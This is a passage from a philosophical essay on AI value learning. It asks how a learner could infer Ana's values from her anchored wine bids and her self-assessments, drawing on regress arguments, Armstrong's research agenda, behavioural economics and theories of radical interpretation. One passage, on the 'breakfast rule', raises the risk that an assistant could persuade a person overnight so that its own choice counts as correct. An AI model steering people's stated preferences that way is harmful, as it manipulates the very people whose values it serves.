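Even a single gap may be large. Assuming that a random number does not change what wine is worth ruled out the greedy reading of Ana, but it did not settle the choice between 40 and 25. Closing the gap completely may take many more assumptions, but they would be about her values and biases, and the learner would not need a new set for each level of talk.

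### What a learner gains by asking

The chain still fairly describes a learner that asks questions one at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner can already predict everything Ana does. A real learner can't, so her answers give it new information.

Suppose the learner considers four policies that Ana might have and, for each policy, a sensible reading and its sign-flipped counterpart. That makes eight equally likely hypotheses, or 3 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is what the learner gains from a yes-or-no answer that could equally well have gone either way. The total has two parts:

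uncertainty about the planner and reward = uncertainty about the policy + uncertainty that remains once the policy is known.

Telling the eight hypotheses apart takes three bits of information. Two well-chosen questions supply two of those bits by identifying the policy, which leaves two hypotheses. No number of further questions can supply the third bit, because the answers would be the same under both.

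The early questions were worth asking, so another one may look worth asking too. Whenever the learner acts on an answer, it also relies on an interpretation of that answer that it has not yet justified. Describing the problem as a chain of questions is accurate on both points. The description is misleading only if readers take it to mean that the learner lacks time and would succeed if it could ask infinitely many questions.

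### When an endless series does harm

Some endless series are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of an object, the set that contains only that object, the set that contains only that set, and so on. Few people object to this series, because each set depends on the one before it and the first set depends on the object.

An endless regress is like an endless line of borrowers. Anne needs a bag of sugar and borrows one from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. Anne now has sugar, but nobody has any less than before, so it seems to have come from nowhere.

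Ana's statements resemble both series. Each is true because of the level below it: S₃ because of S₂, S₂ because of S₁, and S₁ because of what she values. This is as harmless as the series of sets. The philosopher Daniel Nolan makes the same point about a different regress, in which one state of affairs makes endlessly many descriptions true. But a learner that trusts S₁ because of S₂, and S₂ because of S₃, is in Anne's position, because it has no independent reason to trust any statement in the series.

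Graham Priest's example clarifies what the learner lacks. He imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if its neighbour activates it, and an active neighbour always does. The objects are therefore either all active or all passive. If they are all active, each neighbour's state explains the next object's, but nothing in the row explains why they are all active rather than all passive. Priest concludes that any explanation must come from outside the row. Ana's confirmations are likewise all true or all false, and the learner has to look outside the series to find out which.

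Priest doesn't think his row is defective, because each object in it has its own explanation. But to choose a bid, the learner needs the fact that remains unexplained.

Peter Klein, who defends endless chains of reasons, argues that one belief can be a reason for another without passing on any justification of its own. It might be enough, for example, that the first makes the second probable. This would give the learner another answer to the regress. Ana's "yes, I stand by that" could be a good reason to believe her if people who say it are usually right, even if the learner has never proved that they are.

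This reasonably describes how people learn from one another without first establishing that everyone is reliable. But how often Ana is right when she says she stands by something depends on her planner, which the learner is trying to find. A learner that assumed the opposite about her planner would treat the same words as evidence for the opposite conclusion, and neither learner could find out from Ana which of them was right.

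### Chain, circle or assumption

Philosophers have known since antiquity that the alternatives to an endless chain have their own problems. Sextus Empiricus probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), and his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* describes five arguments for suspending judgement. Three of them form a trilemma. Anyone who tries to prove a claim must give a further proof for each proof without end, argue in a circle, or start from something they merely assume.

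His illustration is close to the learner's situation. People disagree about both what they perceive and what they think. If we settle a dispute about perception with another perception, the second perception needs confirming too. If we settle it by thought, and then confirm the thought by perception, we have argued in a circle.

The same argument applies if we replace perception and thought with Ana's bids and remarks. If a learner checks her remarks only against more remarks, it never finishes. If it instead uses her remarks to interpret her bids and her bids to interpret her remarks, its reasoning is circular, unless the coherence of her behaviour as a whole counts as evidence in its own right.

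That leaves assumption, to which Sextus Empiricus has three objections. One is that if you may assume something without proof, I am equally entitled to assume the opposite. For example, a learner could assume either that Ana describes her mistakes accurately or that she always gets them the wrong way round.

He adds that a false assumption ruins any argument that rests on it, and that even a true one looks suspect when someone assumes it without proof. If Ana misdescribes her mistakes, a learner that assumes she is reliable will misjudge the bids she comments on. If she is reliable, the learner will judge them correctly but won't have shown why anyone should trust its conclusions.

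His last objection is that someone who assumes a premise might as well assume the conclusion. Instead of assuming that Ana is reliable about her mistakes, a learner could assume that 25 is the right bid and not ask her at all. A designer who would rather assume that she is reliable needs to explain why.

The comparison with the sceptics has limits. They recommend suspending judgement, but an assistant buying wine for Ana can't do that, because not bidding is also a choice and may be a bad one for her. Sextus Empiricus also treats opposite assumptions as equally credible, whereas Theorem 1 and the sign flip show only that Ana's policy doesn't favour either one. There could still be other reasons to favour one.

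The trilemma applies to physics as much as to wine, so it cannot explain why Ana's case is especially hard. Her case is especially hard because the sign-flipped reading is a specific alternative that fits all the evidence from her behaviour but implies the opposite bid.

### Why one more premise does not help

If the learner has to assume something, it matters where the assumption goes. Lewis Carroll's short 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* is about an attempt to put an assumption in the wrong place. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody responded to it in Carroll's lifetime, but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

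Achilles starts from two premises:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but refuses to accept that Z follows. Achilles asks it to grant another premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, because that would require a further premise (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles has almost filled his notebook, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached step one thousand and one.

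Achilles's mistake is to write down the rule of inference as another premise. A rule only helps someone who uses it to get from the premises to the conclusion.

The learner can make the same mistake. It has recorded that Ana said the 40 was a mistake, but it needs a rule for inferring from her statement that the 40 was a mistake. If it asks her for one and she says, "When I call something a mistake, believe me," it has recorded a second statement and needs a rule for using that one as well. However many such statements it stores, the inference from what Ana said to what is true has to be part of how it processes them. In a learner that works with probabilities, that inference depends on the weights P(p) it gives to different planners before it hears her. A designer who hopes that enough human statements will also determine how the learner should use them is in the same position as Achilles.

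Achilles is right that Z follows from A and B, and the Tortoise is being obtuse in doubting it. But a learner can reasonably doubt that the 40 was a mistake when the only evidence is that Ana said so. A learner built to believe the opposite of whatever she says about her mistakes would also avoid the regress. Carroll's story is therefore a reason to build in some rule, but it doesn't help a designer choose between believing Ana and believing the opposite.

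### Interpreting an interpretation

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem about following rules, and Saul Kripke turned it into a sceptical argument in 1982. In the example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 is asked to add 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as plus for small numbers and 5 for all others. Every sum they have done fits this suggestion, so perhaps they should have answered 5. They may reply that they learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret that instruction too.

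One response is that people mean whatever they are disposed to answer, but this makes their mistakes count as correct answers. Smith, for example, never carries when she adds, so she gives 28 as the sum of 19 and 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", 28 is correct. The greedy reading treats Ana the same way. Whatever she bids counts as what she values, so no bid can be a mistake.

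Jared Warren tries to leave room for error by looking at the answers people reliably give in normal conditions, such as when they aren't drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't settle whether a clear-headed person who answers 125 means plus and is right, or means some other operation and is wrong. A learner that listened to Ana only when she was sober and rested would have a similar problem, because in that state she might describe her mistakes correctly or misdescribe them in the same way every time.

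John McDowell thinks the sceptic is wrong to assume that understanding always requires an interpretation. Alexander Miller develops this into an account in which people apply a rule directly, without further inference, because training has brought them into a practice of following rules of that sort. If that is right, a value learner must also respond to some of Ana's words without consulting another interpretation, and training might teach it to do so. This would explain how the learner stops interpreting, but it would not show that the learner stops in the right place. People who share a practice can also share a mistaken view of which choices are errors, and a learner trained on their responses would pick it up.

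Kripke's problem differs from the learner's in two ways. His sceptic doubts what words mean, whereas the learner can know exactly what Ana means by "mistake" and still not know whether she made one. The sceptic also concludes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what the speaker means. Theorem 1 is much narrower, because it is only about behaviour. Two readings that agree on everything Ana would do and say might still differ about what happens in her head, so evidence about her mental processes could help decide between them.

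### Four tests for a stopping point

A learner has to stop somewhere, and none of these philosophers set out to judge where a value learner should. The four tests proposed here are based on the difficulties they raise. A stopping point is principled if:

1. There is a reason to stop there and not one level away.
2. The reason does not rest on another remark by the same speaker.
3. The reason excludes rival readings, including the sign-flipped one.
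4. The resulting method gets clear cases such as anchoring right.

Requiring a reason to stop at a particular level answers the objection that a learner might as well assume its conclusion. A designer who accepts second-level statements because the budget ran out could just as well have stopped one level earlier or later. But if people turned out to have much better evidence about particular purchases than about their reliability in general, that would be a reason to accept self-assessments and go no further.

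Another remark by Ana can't supply the reason, because it would only extend a series of remarks that are either all true or all false. Other people's remarks and physical evidence can still be used, but only if they help exclude the rival readings.

We can check whether a reason does this by supposing that the sign-flipped reading is correct and asking whether the reason would change. If the reason is that Ana's statements all agree with one another, it would not change, because she would make the same statements on either reading. The same is true of any reason that consists entirely of what she does or says. To pass, a reason has to include something else, such as a fact about how her mind works or a normative assumption.

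To handle anchoring correctly, a method only has to conclude that the number on the machine makes no difference to what the wine is worth to Ana. It does not have to conclude that 25 is the correct bid, since Ariely and colleagues doubted that people have ready-made prices in mind. The greedy reading fails this test because it scores the two bids differently depending on the number. The anchored reading and its sign-flipped version both pass, because each scores the bids the same way after either number. A method can therefore handle anchoring correctly and still get Ana's values backwards, so excluding the sign-flipped reading requires a separate test.

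The method also fails if it finds errors where there are none. If Ana bids more after learning that the bottle holds twice as much wine as she thought, she is responding to a relevant fact, and the method should not classify this as a bias.

Calling any of these cases clear is itself a normative assumption, which a buyer who enjoyed being anchored might reject. The test therefore can't prove that a stopping point is correct, but it does give us good reason to reject one that fails. A method that doesn't classify paying more for wine after seeing a random number as a mistake is unlikely to do better when people disagree about what counts as one.

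## Can a learner simply decide which self-assessments count as true?

A designer who has to assume something about Ana could turn the assumption into a definition. For example, the designer could define Ana's values as whatever she says they are at breakfast the day after an auction, when she is rested and nobody has argued with her. If she then says that the 40 was a mistake, it was a mistake. Her statement determines what her values are rather than providing evidence about them, just as a club's vote determines who its treasurer is.

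Armstrong treats normative assumptions in general this way. Since they do not come from observation, no observation can show he has picked the wrong ones. In *Normative assumptions* he uses them to define what counts as rational and what a person's reward is. He judges a proposed definition by whether people would be comfortable adopting it.

Such a definition ends the regress in one step. For S₁, Ana's statement that the 40 was a mistake, the designer stipulates:

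R scores 25 above 40 exactly when Ana would say S₁ at breakfast.

The learner only has to predict what Ana would say, which is part of her policy, and it doesn't need S₂ to support S₁. If she would say S₁, the learner can reject the sign-flipped reading, because that reading's reward function scores 40 above 25. Several planners, including the anchored one and the indifferent one, could still produce her bids from the remaining reward function, but an assistant buying this wine for her doesn't need to know which planner is hers.

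The drawback of the breakfast rule is that it counts whatever Ana says at breakfast as right, even if she has misremembered the auction. The greedy reading does the same with whatever she bids.

The rule also gives power to anyone who can influence her before she speaks. If the assistant persuades her overnight that 40 was a fair price, then under the rule 40 was the right bid and the assistant made no error. Armstrong acknowledged this danger in his 2019 research agenda. Asking a question can create a preference, and a system that benefits from particular answers has a reason to steer people towards them. The designer therefore has to add rules about influence, which are further stipulations.

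Finally, a learner could apply the definition flawlessly and reach a result that everyone dislikes, including Ana at lunch. The learner would not have made a mistake about her values, because the problem would be the designer's choice of definition.

### Which statements should define her values?

If the designer counts everything Ana says, the definition has to weigh her answers against one another, because her verdict on the 40 depends on what people have told her beforehand. If every answer counts equally, a friend who asks her the same question fifty times in the same way can change what she values under that definition.

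A narrower definition counts only the answers Ana gives under set conditions. Armstrong's 2019 agenda relies on short hypothetical questions about situations close to people's present ones. Her answer to "What would you have bid if the machine had been switched off?" would count, but her answer to a question asked after a twenty-minute talk about the vineyard would not, because the talk could sway her. This protects Ana from clever persuaders, but it also favours her first thoughts. A designer who believes that people judge best after hearing both sides would set almost the opposite conditions.

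Armstrong's earlier proposal, in *Normative assumptions*, starts from how people decide that something is a bias. He thinks rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter. Nobody objects when he prefers cereal to curry in the morning and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. Two choices conflict only if the situations are the same in every respect that matters, and logic can't determine which respects matter.

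His three variants of the anchoring experiment show why this matters. The same gap in payments could follow from random numbers, from private insults and compliments, or from public ones, yet he calls the response to random numbers a bias and the response to public insults and compliments rational.

He explains these verdicts by the stories people tell about themselves, which he calls narratives. In these stories, a few complex emotions such as shame and joy explain much of their behaviour. People regard a small, isolated preference as a quirk they could lose without changing who they are. Anchoring experiments typically take place in a calm room, where the random number is unrelated to anything the buyer cares about. The story therefore contains no motive for paying more, and people conclude that paying extra is an error. An insult does provide a motive, and an audience strengthens it.

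This is why Armstrong wants a system to learn the main emotions and narratives before it interprets what people say. Suppose Ana says, "The number pushed me up." A system that recognised she was calm would treat this as a report of a bias. If she said, "His sneering pushed me down," the system might conclude that she did not want to reward a rude seller. Armstrong expects this method to be more stable than letting a machine form its own categories from many answers. He also hopes it would uncover preferences people are unaware of but would endorse.

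The reader who imagined a buyer happily paying to be anchored makes the same point about the "money pump", a series of trades that each appeal to someone but together leave them poorer. Writers often use money pumps to demonstrate irrationality, but the demonstration fails if the person enjoys the trades, so they also need a psychological account of what people care about. This supports Armstrong's starting point, but a system built on his narratives could classify a harmless taste as a bias. For example, Ana may simply like paying round sums, which is a small, isolated preference with no grand emotion behind it.

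### A procedure that people may partly rewrite

The 2019 agenda gives Ana more say. Armstrong starts with the judgements she makes in her mental models, for example that one outcome is better than another or that some action was foolish. He defines these as her basic preferences, and acknowledges that the facts don't require this choice. The procedure weights each preference by how strongly she holds it, then adds them together.

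Ana also has meta-preferences, which are preferences about her preferences, such as a wish to be free of bias. These raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. In an invented example, her judgement that 40 is a good bid has a weight of 3, and her judgement that 25 is better has a weight of 2. She wishes that random numbers didn't affect her, and this wish halves the weight of any judgement they influenced. Both bids followed a random number, so the weights become 1.5 and 1. The first judgement still outweighs the second, so her wish to be unbiased hasn't decided which bid was the mistake. If she also wants to be thriftier, and this halves the weight of the higher bid again, the weights become 0.75 and 1, and the judgement for 25 outweighs the one for 40.

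Armstrong lets meta-preferences about the procedure change it, but only in specified ways. "Give simple preferences extra weight" is acceptable because it applies to a step in the procedure, whereas "the final result should be simple" is not. Each meta-preference may refer only to those below it. Otherwise, a wish for simple values, being simple itself, could keep increasing its own weight. The designers' initial method also combines the meta-preferences about method, including any that reject it. The agenda stops the regress here, because although Ana can change the method, she can't choose the one that first processes her request to change it.

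### How economists decide what counts as a mistake

Economists face a similar problem when they advise governments. They traditionally judge what is good for people by what people choose, but this gives no clear answer when someone's choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) deal with this by stipulating a definition of welfare in terms of choice, without claiming that choices reveal an underlying goal.

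Bernheim and Rangel distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", such as exposure to an anchor, which may affect a choice but which an adviser disregards in judging the result. They count one option as clearly better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose that Ana's bids are the most she would pay. After either number, she would buy the bottle at 20 and refuse it at 50, so an assistant should do the same. At 30 she would buy after the high number and refuse after the low one, so Bernheim and Rangel would not rank either choice above the other.

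An adviser could avoid the conflict by treating "wine bought after a high number" and "wine bought after a low number" as different goods. The greedy reading does much the same. Bernheim and Rangel object that if every detail of a situation became part of the goods, we could learn nothing about one choice from another. They suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when somebody else chooses. A red car is still red if an adviser picks it, so its colour is part of the option. For an arbitrary number, they appeal to common sense, and they accept that economists will disagree about harder cases.

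They also discard some choices. They treat a choice as suspect if the person misperceived the options because of poor attention, memory or forecasting, and as a mistake if the person's choices in better conditions contradict it. For example, American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right, are not showing a preference for being run over.

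On this view, some self-assessments deserve more attention than others. Bernheim and Rangel would suspect a choice if the person said it was a mistake caused by overlooking or misunderstanding some information. Ana might say, "I thought it was a magnum," and anyone can check that against the label. If she says, "The number pushed me up," she hasn't identified anything she misunderstood. Unless psychologists showed that the number had distorted her attention or memory, neither of her bids would be a mistake in this sense, and the answer would remain somewhere between 25 and 40.

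Bernheim and Rangel also consider letting people resolve conflicts between their choices by choosing among them. They reject this because a choice between choices is just another choice, and someone has to decide to give it more authority. Justifying that decision with a still higher choice starts a series with "no logical stopping point", in which each level might contradict the one below. Instead, they look for evidence about how people process information.

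Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, finds a circle in many other definitions of a mistake. Economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistaken. He illustrates the difficulty with an invented couple, Norman and Norma, who agree on a formula that predicts what people choose:

choose the option with the highest s, among those whose u exceeds some threshold.

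Norman thinks that u measures how good an option is and s measures how noticeable it is, so he thinks people choose the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma reverses the two, so she thinks people choose the best option among those they notice. They use the same formula but disagree about which choices serve people well.

Another criterion lets the person who made a choice decide whether it was irrational. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, presents an idea he developed with David Schmeidler, that behaviour is irrational for someone if an analysis of it would embarrass them. The analysis can't use facts the person didn't have, since a reasonable bet can lose, or reasoning they could not have done. In many classes Gilboa has taught, students changed their choices when he only reworded the options, and none of them defended this. He concludes that such changes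 are probably irrational and failing to play perfect chess is not, since most people aren't embarrassed by it.

If Ana winces when we show her her two bids side by side, the bids are irrational by her own standards. But her embarrassment is about the pair, so it does not show whether 40 or 25 was wrong. Gilboa also points out that embarrassment is hard to measure, that people may be able to manipulate how they express it, and that it depends on education and culture. If two people make the same inconsistent choices and only the brighter one understands the criticism, only that person counts as irrational.

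*Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) defended the definition as a practical tool. If people want to change their choices once they understand a theory of rational choice, the theory is worth teaching to them; otherwise, theorists should change it. That is a good reason for a teacher to adopt the definition, but the definition is less useful to Ana's assistant, which has to choose a bid even if nothing embarrasses her.

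### Could a definition of someone's values be wrong?

Critics can always ask why a designer chose these statements and this way of combining them. Armstrong concedes that some of his choices are arbitrary. *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a condensed version of the 2019 proposal, predicts that any way of handling contradictory meta-preferences will be contentious. It defends stating one explicitly so that others can criticise and improve it. Armstrong hopes that different starting points will lead to different but acceptable results.

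In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that designers could extend people's everyday preferences first and then fit them to their meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences. He didn't know which would be better and thought that experiments would have to show it. Experiments could reveal which methods collapse or produce absurdities, but they could not show that a method had found Ana's values without some standard for recognising them.

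*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises the more practical worry that people are poor guides to how a machine should combine their preferences. They often recommend principles that would be disastrous in practice, so each extra level of such advice makes the result less trustworthy. The post suggests relying less on hand-designed parts and more on large learned models, which proved better at recognising images. A commenter proposes that the machine find cases where plausible interpretations of people's values conflict, and ask people about those. The reply is that people can't reliably tell a machine what they value through text, even with prompting. If so, learned models would not remove the need to decide which answers to accept.

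Different cultures would also choose different definitions, as Armstrong admits. Bernheim gives the example of people who plan to save money but spend it when the time comes. Economists often treat the plan as the true preference and the spending as a lapse. He says one could equally argue that happiness comes from living in the moment and that people overthink their plans. Many cultures value living in the moment, and he wonders whether economists who favour the plan are successful workaholics who want others to be more like them.

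One response is to keep only the conclusions that hold under different definitions. A commenter on the condensed agenda suggests working out a person's preferences under several theories of mind and keeping what the results have in common. If one culture's definition makes 25 the most Ana should pay and another's makes it 40, then under both definitions she should buy at 20 and refuse at 50. But somebody has to decide which theories to include, and including one that reverses all her preferences would remove the overlap.

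Realists about values object that some things are good or bad whatever anyone decides. In 2019, a critic of Armstrong's proposals imagined that the true morality was to maximise total happiness, and that a machine built on people's own preferences devoted only a small part of the universe's resources to it, which the critic thought would be terrible. Armstrong replied that he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular view of morality, but did not expect to meet such a person. He was also willing to add some realist assumptions, since he saw this as a small shift among adequate outcomes. This won't satisfy realists, who think some of those outcomes may be far worse than others.

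Another participant in the discussion observed that any approach must at some point defer to a framework that someone specified in advance. This is a fair defence of stipulating some rule, but not of any particular rule. A realist can treat the breakfast rule as a hypothesis about what is good for Ana and ask what reason there is to believe it, so for the realist the regress continues.

A reader of the 2019 agenda rejected the realist's question. The reader argued that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some model of them. On this view, once designers have specified a procedure and a model, there are no further "actual preferences" for the machine to check itself against. Armstrong agreed, and gave this as one reason he speaks of synthesising preferences rather than learning them. Bernheim has similar doubts about "true preferences". He thinks people probably weigh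 up the many sides of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. This would fit the finding by Ariely and colleagues that students had no set price in mind for wine.

Even if there are no actual preferences to discover, designers still need a way to choose a procedure. The same reader thought designers should aim to model people as they want to be modelled. But that is another want, and designers have to find out what it is before they have the procedure that defines wants. Armstrong's agenda also allows people to reject the procedure's output because of considerations it could not fully capture. If the synthesis of Ana's preferences recommended total loneliness because company is sometimes painful, the designers would want to reject it, and they could do so only if the procedure's definition of her preferences were not final.

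### Stipulation and the four tests

The breakfast rule stops at an arbitrary level, since the designer could just as easily have defined Ana's values by her lunchtime opinion of what she said at breakfast. Bernheim and Rangel have a better reason for taking "I thought it was a magnum" seriously, because evidence about labels and memory bears on it directly. That reason doesn't extend to her general claims about her own reliability. Armstrong starts with emotions on the grounds that human feedback is better at some distinctions than others. If experiments supported that claim, it could also justify a particular stopping point.

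The designer can stipulate which of Ana's self-assessments count as true without relying on her to vouch for herself. But if the designer justifies the breakfast rule by citing Ana's claim that she is most honest over breakfast, the rule depends on her word again.

The rule can exclude the sign-flipped reading, but a mirror-image rule would exclude the anchored one just as firmly. The mirror-image rule would score 25 above 40 exactly when Ana would *deny* at breakfast that the 40 was a mistake. Sextus Empiricus would say the designer is equally entitled to either rule. Hardly anyone would choose the mirror image, since most of us believe that what people say is a better guide to their own good than its opposite. This belief is a normative assumption, which the test permits, and without it the breakfast rule has no advantage over its rival.

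Different stipulations handle anchoring differently. The breakfast rule fails if Ana says at breakfast that both bids were right, because it then makes the random number relevant to what the wine is worth. Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives the right verdict because it treats the number as an ancillary condition and can treat bottle size as part of the option. Armstrong's emotions and narratives also give the right verdict, but he used anchoring to work them out, so this is weak evidence that they would succeed elsewhere. The result of his 2019 procedure would depend on how strongly Ana wants to ignore random numbers and how much weight the designers give that wish.

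## Does understanding a speaker already require assuming that they are mostly rational?

The breakfast rule is better than its mirror image only if what people say is a better guide to their own good than the opposite of what they say. Some philosophers of language think that anyone who understands other people must already believe something like this. They argue that an interpreter who didn't assume that speakers are mostly right, and mostly make sense, could never work out what they were saying, and so would have no statements to doubt. If that is correct, the learner doesn't need to choose a stopping point for the regress, because it already accepted one when it treated the sounds Ana makes as English.

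### Interpreting people from scratch

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. The linguist can only try out sentences in various situations and see whether the speakers agree. The word for "not", for example, should turn a sentence they accept into one they reject. If a translation made the speakers accept plain contradictions, Quine would blame the translation. *Rationality and Charity* (Thagard and Nisbett, 1983) quotes his view that, past a certain point, silliness in a speaker is "less likely than bad translation". Philosophers call this policy the principle of charity, which means interpreting people as mostly right and consistent.

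Donald Davidson argued that understanding anyone requires charity. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he gives the example of a friend who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have mistaken one boat for the other, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more probably uses the word "yawl" differently. His remark depends on both what he believes and what his words mean, just as Ana's policy depends on both her planner and her reward function.

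An interpreter who knows neither what a speaker believes nor what the speaker's sentences mean has to begin by assuming one of them. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs largely agree with the interpreter's own, and matches each sentence to whatever is the case when the speaker accepts it. The interpreter can then revise the result, allowing for errors that have an explanation. For Davidson, charity is therefore "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". He sees no sense in worrying that charity might lead us into massive error, because there are no mistakes to make until we have matched up the sentences.

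Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, adds desires to the problem. We know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he would behave in other circumstances, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis is not asking how anyone could find these things out. He wants to know what would make one account of them correct, and proposes six constraints, of which four matter most here:

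- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, in our opinion.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to share a convention of speaking the truth in their language.
- Manifestation: he is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.

The other two principles require that the rules of Karl's language be finite and that his beliefs be the same whether expressed in his language or ours. Lewis prefers to apply Charity and Rationalization first, treating Karl's speech as a kind of behaviour, and then work out what his words mean. A learner that followed this order would form a view of what Ana wants before taking her self-assessments at face value.

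### Expecting people to make our mistakes

Crude charity leads us to interpret people as being right more often than they are. Richard Grandy, in *Reference, Meaning and Belief* (1973), describes a guest who has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with the martini is a philosopher." The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water from it, and he is not a philosopher. A philosopher in the garden, out of sight, is drinking the only martini at the party. Under charity, we would take the remark to be about the man in the garden, because that makes it true. Grandy thinks the guest is obviously talking about the man in view and is wrong. His alternative, the principle of humanity, is to interpret people so that their beliefs and desires relate to one another and to the world as ours do. This allows us to interpret the guest as mistaken, because we would have made the same mistake.

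Lewis builds a similar idea into his version of charity. There must be one method of learning from evidence, and one set of basic values, that would roughly account for both Karl and us:

method(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and method(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

values(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and values(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires.

The match is only approximate because upbringing affects both. Karl's upbringing may or may not have taught him to distrust hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel.

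This handles anchoring well. Ana could see that the machine was random, so the shared method gives her no reason to think the number is evidence about the wine. Few people care whether their bids match a machine's output, so the shared values don't give her a reason to pay more either. The gap of 15 is therefore an error. But these principles don't determine what the bottle is worth to her. Her taste in wine may differ from ours, like a taste for eel. Asking what we would have bid in her place doesn't settle it either, because the number would have swayed us too.

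### What charity does with Ana's remark

Suppose Ana says, "The number swayed me," and adds that she should have bid 25. The principle of charity counts against the view that she is a consistent inverter, who always says the opposite of the truth about herself. If she inverted everything, and said "it's raining" only in dry weather, Davidson's interpreter would conclude that she uses "raining" to mean dry. The inverter who is a problem for the learner is truthful about the weather and wrong only about her own mistakes. Perhaps she uses "mistake" to mean a good choice, but then she would have to change the word's meaning whenever she talked about other people's mistakes. If she uses the word as we do, she is wrong about a whole subject for no reason we can relate to her evidence or upbringing.

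Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later allowed for exceptional people, comparing them to a faulty pocket calculator. If a hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17, it means that in every calculator of the same model, even a faulty one where the state has unusual effects, because we interpret the model as a whole. We likewise interpret a person by the scheme that best fits human beings in general. One person could then be an inverter, but most people could not, because a different scheme would fit them better. This gives the learner a reason to start with odds that favour Ana's reliability, although it doesn't determine how high they should be. Everyone could still share a narrow fault, such as misjudging how numbers affect their bids, without any change in what "bid" or "want" means.

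The sign-flipped reading also fits these principles poorly. Applied to the rest of Ana's life, it implies that she wants the opposite of almost everything she pursues. For Lewis, desires are states that normally give people reasons for what they do. A reward function that almost always counts against Ana's actions therefore doesn't describe what she wants, even if it fits her behaviour.

Charity is less helpful about which of her few errors are errors. One could try counting how often Ana is wrong under each reading:

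| Reading | Her bid of 40 | Her bid of 25 | "I should have bid 25" | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | wrong | right | true | 1 |
| Anchored, sign-flipped | right | wrong | false | 2 |
| Greedy | right | right | false | 1 |
| Greedy, sign-flipped | wrong | wrong | true | 2 |

The sign-flipped readings lose, but the anchored and greedy readings tie with one error each. On the anchored reading, Ana chose badly and describes her choice correctly, while on the greedy reading she chose well and wrongly criticises herself. Further evidence can break the tie in either direction, depending on how the learner collects it. If Ana bids 40 after each of ten high numbers and comments on one of the bids, the anchored reading has ten errors and the greedy reading has one. If she makes one such bid and repeats her comment ten times, the counts are reversed.

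Davidson wants the interpreter to consider simplicity, social conditioning and which errors are easy to explain, as well as the number of errors. These considerations favour the anchored reading over the greedy one, since anchoring is a familiar error and a love of matching random numbers is a strange desire. But they also help a reading that does worse on the count, in which the low number pulled her down to 25 and her remark is only the textbook answer. This reading contains two errors, but anyone might make either of them.

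### Sincere but mistaken

The last reading requires Ana to be honestly wrong about herself, and Davidson seems to leave little room for that. In a 1976 paper that Thagard and Nisbett quote, he claims that people are generally right about the mental causes of their emotions and actions, because interpreters have to treat them as right. Ana's remark is about such a cause, so on his view it would be true unless there were a special reason to doubt it.

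Thagard and Nisbett reply that this is an empirical claim and that experiments contradict it. When psychologists find out what influenced people's behaviour and then ask them about it, people sometimes name factors that had no effect and deny the ones that did. A whole community can share such an error. Ernest Gellner reported that the Berbers of central Morocco believed God chose the holders of a certain religious status, when the surrounding tribesmen actually chose them by using their services. An interpreter who insisted on reading this belief as true would misunderstand how the society worked.

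Davidson could accept these cases as explicable errors, since he says only that people are right in general. But then the learner can't use charity to determine whether Ana's remark is one of the exceptions. She could be right about the wine, the weather, her friends and most of her motives, and still be wrong about every anchor that has affected her.

### What a cooperative speaker would mean

Linguists use a related assumption to explain how people convey more than their words literally mean. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, with listeners expecting speakers to follow certain maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, keep to the point, and be clear. If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers, "There's a garage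 round the corner," the driver assumes the garage is open, because the answer would otherwise be useless to him.

Grice's account explains why "the number swayed me" sounds like a confession. If the learner asks Ana whether her bid of 40 was a mistake, saying that the number affected her doesn't directly answer the question. The learner assumes that her reply is relevant and concludes that she means yes. If she had said, "The vineyard's reputation swayed me," the learner would conclude that she was defending her bid. The learner interprets the two replies differently because of the normative assumption about random numbers, which doesn't come from Grice's maxims. The maxims also don't guarantee that Ana's answer is accurate, because she can misjudge her evidence while doing her best to follow them.

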